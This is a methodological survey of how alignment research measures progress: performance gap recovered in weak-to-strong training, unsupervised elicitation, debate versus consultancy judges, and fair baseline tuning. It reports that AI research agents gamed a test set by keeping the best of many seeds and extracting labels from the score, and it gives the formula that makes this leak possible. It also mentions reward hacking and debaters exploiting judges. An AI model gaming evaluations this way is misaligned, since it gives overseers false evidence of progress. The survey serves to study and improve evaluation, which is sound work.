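Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including the errors, and 1 for a student that does as well as if it had been trained on true labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels is the baseline that any improved method has to beat.

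With models from the GPT-4 family, students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, the baseline's PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the student and supervisor were close in size. For predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1.

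Burns, Izmailov and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, training with this term did slightly worse than the baseline.

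Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also measured how much a method could gain by using true labels where it shouldn't. On the language datasets, stopping training when accuracy on the true test labels was highest raised the baseline's PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by 0.10 compared with choosing the stopping point from weak labels. They call this use of true labels "cheating" and don't count it as a method. If a paper stopped a new method this way but trained the baseline to the end, it could report a gain of 0.15 that came only from the choice of stopping point.

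The strong model's prompted performance can also serve as the floor, because the model may already do the task when asked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found that for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, but the strong model scores 70 from a prompt without examples. The student's PGR is 0.6 if the floor is the supervisor's score, but only 0.2 if it is the prompted score. The first value measures how far the student surpassed its supervisor, and the second measures how much the weak labels added to what the model could already do.

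### Do later methods beat ordinary fine-tuning?

In 2024, EleutherAI tested proposed improvements to weak-to-strong training, using a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. Ordinary weak-to-strong training had a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. On four others, every model scored above 0.999, so the PGR was meaningless. The methods tested included three changes to the loss, using the student to relabel its own training data, and using probes to filter or replace the weak labels. None consistently beat ordinary training.

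The confidence term came closest, with a better result on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin flip, the probability of 16 or more wins would be about 1 in 75. But the tests EleutherAI used also account for the size of each difference, and they gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the five losses were probably large compared with the wins. The result is consistent with that of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, whose confidence term also had little effect on models of about this size.

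EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, where the student stays below the ceiling, the remaining gap must consist of things the ceiling model learned from the true labels, such as a dataset's conventions. A supervised ceiling can't separate what a model already knew from what the labels taught it.

Later papers, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), keep the same three steps and formula. The basic effect is less reliable when the data change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on 19 kinds of corrupted images, and on 11 of them the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size. This agrees with the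 earlier chess results but not with the results on the language datasets, where the PGR rose with the size of the student.

The largest reported gain comes from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* calls the 0.23 a human baseline, but it comes from two people tuning existing methods for a week, so it doesn't measure what people could achieve by inventing new ones.

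The 0.97 is also a score on a test set that the agents could query as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others extracted labels from the PGR itself. Changing one of *n* predictions changes the PGR by

±1 / [n × (ceiling − floor)],

with scores written as fractions, and the sign reveals whether the new prediction is correct. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that researchers should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They tried two of the ideas on mathematics and programming data. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they applied one of the agents' top ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training tools, it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The evidence supports large gains on small models, but not yet a method that works at any scale.

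One of the agents' ideas, with a PGR of 0.93, used CCS as a component. It used agreement with the weak labels to choose the probe's direction, whereas the original method used test labels.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, claim to match training on true labels without a supervisor of any kind. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. It maximizes

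U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ and α balances the two parts. The penalty for contradictions stops the method from giving every example the same label, which would be very predictable. For instance, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct. ICM starts with a few random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It always keeps a change that raises U and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, though less often as the search goes on. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

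The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama models. The zero-shot figures are approximate. "GPT-4o labels" means fine-tuning the same model on labels from GPT-4o.

| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | GPT-4o labels | ICM | Supervised reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
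| Guessing an author's gender | – | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Choosing the better answer (Alpaca) | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

ICM has a PGR of 0.96 on GSM8K and 0.97 on TruthfulQA, measured from the zero-shot score. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also included a good control for the possibility that a model tolerates wrong labels so well that any mostly correct set would work. They randomly flipped enough true labels to match the accuracy of ICM's labels. Prompts with ICM's labels always worked substantially better, so tolerance of random errors does not explain the result.

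ICM did no better than guessing on a test it was expected to fail, which used pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM can only find a concept that the model already treats as relevant to the question.

The comparison lacked a baseline between zero-shot and ICM. A pretrained model often does badly on a bare question because it doesn't recognize the task, and a prompt with examples can help even if their labels are random. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) found that prompts with random labels recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompts and prompts with many true labels. If zero-shot accuracy is 50% and the ceiling is 90%, random labels would reach 71 to 87%. A method that scores 89% has a PGR of 0.98 if the floor is zero-shot accuracy, but 0.67 if the floor is a random-label accuracy of 87%, which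 it beats by two points.

The same post tested simpler ways to produce training labels. Fine-tuning on the model's zero-shot answers, after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as fine-tuning on true labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. Another method labels the data with a prompt, puts those labels into the next prompt, and repeats. Anthropic reports that this often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. These results weaken the claim that ICM's scoring and search are necessary, but not the claim that a model can nearly reach its supervised ceiling on these tasks without true labels.

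*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory that covers ICM, repeated relabelling and debate between models. It calls the search for labels unsupervised but the full training process semi-supervised.

The tasks may also have been unusually favourable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets with prominent features unrelated to truth, unbalanced labels, and questions that have no correct answer. Distracting features worsened the performance of all the prompting and probing methods it studied, as they had for CCS. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but didn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic and warns that, without true labels, such failures could go unnoticed in real use.

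### When the ceiling misleads

ICM seems to exceed its supervised reference on Alpaca, but that reference was trained on labels from a single annotator, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. The result shows only that ICM beats training on noisy human labels, and training on correct labels might still do better.

Errors in the *test* labels have a different effect. If a share *e* of them are wrong at random, a method with true accuracy *a* appears to score

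a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, true scores of 60, 72 and 80 become 58, 67.6 and 74. The PGR is still 9.6/16, or 0.6, because the errors shrink both gaps by the same factor, but chance variation now affects it more. Systematic errors are worse because the supervised reference can learn a misconception the annotators share from the training labels and score points for it on the test, while a method that gives the true answer loses points.

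**Easier data.** Researchers sometimes have reliable labels only for easy examples. A reference trained on these may score 75 on hard questions, while one trained on hard examples would score 80. The lower ceiling raises the PGR from 0.6 to 0.8, as undertraining did. Measuring the ceiling on easy test questions lowers the PGR instead. If the reference scores 90 on them, a method that scores 72 on hard questions seems to recover only 12/30 of the gap, or 0.4. All three scores have to come from the same test questions, and the reference should be trained on examples as hard as those in the test.

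**A PGR above 1 can be genuine**, because a supervised reference is one trained model, not the best possible one. But it often means the method had an advantage the reference lacked. In another experiment by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 4 model trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons was 6% better at predicting preferences than one trained on 512 human labels. With 5,000 human labels, the supervised model was better on average. The CCS-based method that the agents found averages the predictions of 16 training runs, so a fair ceiling would also average 16 supervised runs. Researchers who find a PGR near or above 1 should give the reference the same number of examples and the same training tricks, then report all three raw scores alongside the ratio.

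## Comparing debate and other oversight protocols with an unaided judge

In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels examples on its own. It could instead get help from stronger models before deciding, although they might mislead it. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising more capable systems, and researchers test solutions by having a weaker judge, human or model, choose between two answers.

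In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an answer assigned at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for the answer it would choose itself.

Debate can outperform consultancy either because two debaters improve the judge's accuracy or because a single adviser lowers it. To tell these apart, researchers also need to measure the judge's accuracy without any help.

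| Comparison with debate | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | Whether debate helps at all |
| Judge with the source text | How far debate makes up for not seeing the text |
| Judge with quotations but no arguments | Whether arguments add anything to the evidence |
| Judge with one adviser | Whether an opponent helps |
| The stronger model's own answer | Whether the judge does better than simply believing the model |
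| Equal reading time and computation | Whether the gain comes from the format or from extra resources |

### Arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some workers had only the story. Others also had excerpts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and a third group had the excerpts and a written argument for each answer.

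On the questions with the most carefully chosen wrong answers, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Without the excerpts-only condition, the study could have reported that debate improves accuracy by 1 to 5 points, even though the excerpts alone were enough to produce this gain.

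The arguments did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments. The 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

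### Debate against one adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations. Most of the debaters and advisers were experienced competitive debaters. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The single adviser in a consultancy could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so judges could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

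When GPT-4 played the debaters and the adviser, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. As an adviser, GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Consultancy is therefore a harder baseline for debate to beat when the adviser is a poor liar.

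The study had no separate group of unaided judges, but judges stated their probabilities before reading any arguments. In 91% of debates these were between 45% and 55%, so an unaided judge would have been close to guessing. The study's scoring rule provides another simple baseline:

score = log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gives to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge continues the session. A judge who says "50%" and stops immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate, −1.24 for human consultancy, −1.20 for AI debate and −1.16 for AI consultancy. Only human debate beat this baseline, even though judges were right well over half the time in all four conditions. The rule penalizes long sessions and confident mistakes: giving the right answer a probability of 5% costs 4.3 points.

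### An unaided judge who cannot see the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection and included a judge who saw only the question and the two answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
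| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 |

The figure for people who could read the story comes from earlier work, and Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher. They limited every transcript to 900 words, so debate could not do better just by giving the judge more to read. The results are good evidence that debate can help a judge who lacks the relevant text.

It is weaker evidence that the arguments themselves help. Software marked which quotations came from the story, and the language-model judge did better with the debaters' quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. It did worse with arguments alone. As in the study with 90-second limits, the evidence seems to matter more than the arguments. Debate may still contribute by giving each side a reason to find quotations the other would leave out.

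### Opposite headlines from the same conversations

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks. In most of them, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and advisers, and four models served as judges. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but its results against an unaided judge were mixed.

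On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All the judges did better still when they could read the article. On text tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the latter judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than with no help.

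Kenton and colleagues then compared debate with open consultancy by reusing the existing consultancies in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen. Its choice was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

How well debate appears to work therefore depends on the baseline. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge on text tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, debate did better than consultancy, about as well as open consultancy, and worse than giving the judge no help. On tasks with a hidden article, debate did better than consultancy but worse than open consultancy.

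A short calculation shows how this can happen. If the adviser is right on a share q of questions, and the judge's accuracy is r when the adviser is right and w when it is wrong, then

consultancy accuracy = qr + (1 − q)w.

Suppose the judge answers correctly 95% of the time when the adviser argues for the right answer (r = 0.95) and 25% of the time when it argues for the wrong one (w = 0.25), and that debate has an accuracy of 75%. If the adviser's side is assigned at random (q = 0.5), consultancy has an accuracy of 60%, 15 points below debate. If the adviser chooses its own side and picks the right answer 84% of the time, consultancy has an accuracy of about 84%, 9 points above debate. The judge is equally trusting in both cases, but in practice w is also likely to change, because the questions that the adviser gets wrong on its own tend to be harder.

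### Is consultancy too weak an opponent?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because its adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%, no matter how much the adviser knew. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have also criticized this baseline.

Michael and colleagues chose the 50% rate to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters can't distinguish true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound truthful. The rate also makes both answers equally likely beforehand, as in debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. However, models normally choose their own answers, so open consultancy is closer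 to ordinary use.

The better reply to this objection is that an opponent protects the judge from a mistaken or dishonest adviser. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by right and wrong advisers. In debate, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones, so the objection still undermines the claim that debate is more accurate than consulting one model. Studies should report how often judges accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, because the value of this protection depends on how often advisers are wrong.

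Researchers can also strengthen the baseline by giving the judge independent cases for both answers, a format called *double consultancy*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared it with debate and ordinary consultancy. Judges were 9.0 points more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy on both easy and hard questions. Debate's lead over double consultancy was only 0.3 points on easy questions (82.5% to 82.2%) and 3.7 on hard ones (65.7% to 62.0%). Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy thus came from the judge hearing both sides, not from the debaters' replies to each other.

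### Studies since 2025

Some recent studies use the judge's answer before the debate as the unaided condition. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recorded people's judgments of claims about COVID-19 before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate led to higher final accuracy than consultancy, both for people who had accepted the scientific consensus and for those who had doubted it.

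Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people with true or false beliefs about little-known technologies for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right after debate, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, but the result is weak evidence that it made people reliable judges.

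Carro and colleagues also tested language models that began without any planted beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more accurate after debate (79.0%) than after consultancy (76.6%), but it had scored 85.3% before the debates. The drop after debate was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, three other proprietary models showed no significant change, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

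A small change in average accuracy can hide larger changes in opposite directions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting *rescues*, in which a method corrects a wrong answer, separately from *regressions*, in which it replaces a right one. When Carro and colleagues planted true or false beliefs in Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy lowered its overall accuracy by only 3.5 points, but accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% with false ones. Debate instead strengthened whichever belief the model already had.

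*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided the 50% problem by using open consultancy as the baseline. A stronger model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended its solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The score was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

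Debate raised this score by 14.0 to 15.7 points for three of five pairs of models and had no significant effect for the other two. With a simpler prompt, one of the three pairs gained only 7.3 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims, but Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

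A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the later rounds added little. In the condition closest to an unaided judge, the judge saw the problem and the solution but no arguments. Another useful baseline is to adopt the critic's own verdict. If that works as well as debate, the judge adds only protection against a dishonest critic. This experiment doesn't test that protection, because its critics were free to say what they believed.

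Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues on nested oversight, in which each system supervises a somewhat stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games studied for a given gap in skill, and the rate fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. Ranking the games doesn't show how a judge aided by debate compares with an unaided judge.

All of these judged debates test whether debate helps a judge at the moment of decision, but debate is mainly proposed as a training method. The matching baseline for debate training is ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Carro and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Kenton and others found less reward hacking (earning high ratings without doing the task as intended) with debate than with this baseline. Another study found that debaters learned to exploit the judge.

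### Spending the same computation on votes

Debate uses far more computation than asking a judge once. Khan and colleagues generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive, so three rounds with two debaters required 96 arguments. A simple alternative is to ask the judge repeatedly and take the majority answer. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability

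p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Voting raises an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.78 but lowers one of 0.40 to 0.35, so it helps on questions the judge usually gets right and hurts on the others. It cannot recover the contents of a story hidden from the judge, so it would hardly weaken Khan and colleagues' main result. It is a stronger alternative to debate in mathematics or logic, where the judge can work out the answer.

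The clearest tests with matched computation concern a different kind of debate, in which models discuss a problem to improve their own answers. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that such debates did no better on reasoning tasks than majority voting over the same number of responses. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that, under the same computation limit, debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. Neither result shows whether debate helps a weak judge supervise a stronger model.

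Studies of judged debate have only partly matched computation across the conditions they compare. Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary comparison with two independent advisers to match the computation spent on generating answers. Khan and colleagues found that voting over several judgments of the same debate raised accuracy by 4 points, but slightly lowered it in consultancy. A debate score that includes voting should therefore be compared with an unaided judge's score that also includes voting.

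Carro and colleagues made this comparison with panels of people, whose majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). Both figures are majority votes, so voting alone cannot explain the gain. With panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, but the increase was not significant. The number of judges was the same before and after the debate, but the unaided panels were not given extra computation to match the debaters'. On tasks where no information is hidden from the judge, a fully matched baseline would also give the unaided judge as many samples as the debaters and judge use together.

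## Tuning the method and its baselines equally

Computation also goes into choosing a method's settings, such as the layer for a probe, the strength of a steering vector or the wording of a prompt. Researchers usually try several settings and keep the one that scores best. If they try 50 settings for their own method and one for the baseline, their method can score higher even if it is no better.

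Suppose that all settings of both methods are equally good, and that their measured scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of one point. A single try is on average 0 points above the mean, while the best of 50 is on average 2.25 points above it. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) gives the general formula for the expected best of n independent scores,

E = ∫ x · n f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

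where f is the density of the scores and F(x) is the probability that one score is at most x. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the result is 1.16 points for five tries and 1.54 for ten.

This advantage disappears if researchers choose the setting on validation data, retrain with new random seeds and report the score on separate test data. But settings usually differ in quality too, so searching also brings a real gain that remains on new data. That gain is not evidence for the method if the baseline would have gained as much from the same search.

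### The expected best score at each budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how a method's score depends on the number of settings tried. Let V be the validation score of one randomly chosen setting. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n of them are, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.

The probability that the best score is exactly v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ. Multiplying by v and adding up gives the expected best score,

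E[best of n] = Σ v [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

Researchers can estimate this from trials they have already run. If they sort the scores of B trials from lowest to highest, the j-th score gets the weight [jⁿ − (j − 1)ⁿ] / Bⁿ. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. It imagines drawing n scores with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. Their unbiased version averages the best score over every set of n different trials, which changes the weight to

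C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In an invented example, five trials of a baseline score 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and five trials of a new method score 40, 50, 62, 76 and 84.

| Trials | Baseline, unbiased | New method, unbiased | Baseline, original formula | New method, original formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 62.4 | 72.0 | 62.4 |
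| 2 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 73.2 | 76.0 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 73.6 | 80.2 |

Researchers plot the result with the number of trials on the horizontal axis and one curve per method. The method with the higher curve at a given budget is the better choice at that budget. Here the baseline is ahead with one trial and the new method is ahead from two onwards, although the original formula puts the baseline ahead at two. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on real document classifiers. With 25 trials of each, the original formula ranked the wrong classifier first at budgets of 20 to 25.

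*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) points out that the calculation needs the score of every trial, not just the best score so far. The calculation also assumes random search, so it does not fit hand tuning, where each trial depends on the results of earlier ones. When the budget n equals the number of trials B, the unbiased formula puts all the weight on the single highest score, so researchers should run more trials than the largest budget they plot. Confidence intervals made by resampling the trials are unreliable here. In the simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

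Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small neural network at classifying film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for tuning budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did better with more. They also re-ran four models from an earlier paper, which predict whether one sentence follows from another. To match the published scores, a simple word-overlap baseline needed about two random trials, while the earlier paper's proposed model needed about 20. These numbers depend on the ranges searched, but they suggest that the proposed model had received more tuning. All four models improved substantially with a large budget, and the best one depended on the budget.

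### Old baselines that caught up

In several cases before 2020, much of the progress claimed in machine learning disappeared when older methods were tuned better. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two designs from 2016, the recurrent highway network and one found by automated search (NAS). It used an automatic tuner for all three. The models have 24 to 28 million parameters, and the scores are perplexities. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

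| Design | Earlier published score, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

After tuning, the LSTM moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues retrained the best models with new seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 is reliable, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is probably real but small. They think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. On a third dataset, the LSTM did not match the best published highway network, which had trained for about ten times as long.

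Copying settings from another dataset can be as harmful as not tuning. A smaller LSTM had a perplexity of 83.2 on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank, and 69.1 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tried 100 random settings on each of seven generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training against a network that classifies images as real or generated. They found no evidence that any other design consistently beat the "non-saturating" GAN from 2014. Their results table only partly supports this. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, a 2017 design called WGAN tied with the 2014 version on handwritten digits and beat it on the other three datasets, scoring 41.3 against 55.0 on faces. The study does show that a worse design can beat a better one if more settings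 are tried for it.

The clearest case is metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tuned each objective for 50 rounds on validation data and averaged ten final training runs. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

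| Objective | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best of the others | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

The remaining gains are at most four points. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 implementation that used only a fraction of the image pairs in each batch. The same implementation set the margin for another old objective, the triplet loss, to 1, although the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the baselines. Some also compared a new objective on a stronger network with old ones on a weaker network, and most tuned directly on the test set.

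### Unequal searches in current research

Even the metric-learning comparison used one learning rate for the networks under every objective. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) shows that using the same settings for every method doesn't tune them equally. It compared LoRA, the fine-tuning method that AxBench used as a baseline for steering, with newer variants. The best learning rate for one variant, LoRA-GA, was more than ten times lower than LoRA's. With learning rates tuned separately, all the methods reached about the same peak accuracy, so a comparison at any shared rate could have made one method look better than the others.

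The choice of layer matters as much for steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tested a shortcut that picks layers by how well they separate two kinds of examples, instead of trying them all. For vectors computed from the last token, the top-ranked layer gave a median of 33% of the improvement that the best layer gave. Researchers who searched every layer for their own method but used such a shortcut for the baseline could therefore report three times the improvement for their method, even if the two were equally good.

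Some papers tune the baselines within a range that may not suit them. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) tuned the strength of several rival steering methods. The candidate strengths for each model were 1 and the range reported for that model in an earlier paper on ODESteer, one of the rivals. For Falcon-7B, this meant 1 and 20 to 23, with nothing in between. CAA, another rival, often improved as the strength increased, so its best strength may lie above the range. Baselines without a comparable strength setting kept their published settings.

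The search can also favour a method over its random controls. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models away from sycophancy and sensibly chose each vector's strength on one half of the questions before testing mostly on the other half. But it chose the strength at which the vector's effect differed most from the average effect of ten random vectors, and then used that same strength for the random vectors. A stricter control would tune the strength of each random vector separately, in the same way.

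Tuning the baseline can change which method ranks higher, as it did with the simple unlearning objectives on Llama 2 7B, or it can confirm the new method's advantage. *Frontier Learning* (2026), on training models to reason, tried six learning rates for two baselines, including the strongest one. None raised the final accuracy above about 35%, well below the new method's accuracy. The check used one random seed and varied only the learning rate, but it rules out the most obvious objection, that the baselines did worse because their learning rate was poorly chosen.

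If several settings change together, a comparison cannot identify which one caused a difference in results. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares vectors from models fine-tuned for one and three epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate also differed, and for some models the layers and steering strength did too. The paper acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra epochs.

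### What else has to be equal

Two methods can receive the same number of trials and still have very different chances. The following also need to match, or the paper has to explain why they don't:

- **Labelled data.** If a probe trains on 500 labelled answers, a language-model monitor should be able to use them too, as examples in its prompt or for fine-tuning.
- **Computation.** This includes the search, the final training and each use of the method. The film-review network took 39 seconds to train on a graphics processor, while logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary one.
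- **Access to the model.** A baseline for a white-box claim may have to do without activations, but it can still use everything else that a black-box user has, such as repeated samples.
- **Prompt-writing effort.** *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search over up to 20 combinations of layer and strength per vector, each tested on five questions. An equal search for prompting would try 20 prompts on the same questions. In AxBench, steering had a larger search than prompting.
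- **The validation set and the measure.** Both methods should choose their settings on the same examples, by the measure that the paper reports. A setting chosen for detection may be a poor one for steering.

Tuning in stages can reduce the compute needed to tune every method equally. For each unlearning method, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) first searched the method-specific settings in short training runs, then tuned the learning rate in full-length runs.

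### Automated researchers against 28 people

Equal search is hardest to arrange when comparing researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the people closed 20%.

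| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to eight hours per idea |
| Scored attempts per failure | About 150 | About four |
| Feedback | A score after every attempt | None |
| Reported result | The best attempt | The best idea |

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas. They add that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. By the formula above, noise alone would put the best of 150 equal methods about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. The benchmarks average about 200 test examples, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The bias would then be about 9 points of accuracy, or 19% of the gap between 50% and 100%. On this rough estimate, luck does not explain the difference of 65 percentage points for deception, although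 feedback might explain it.

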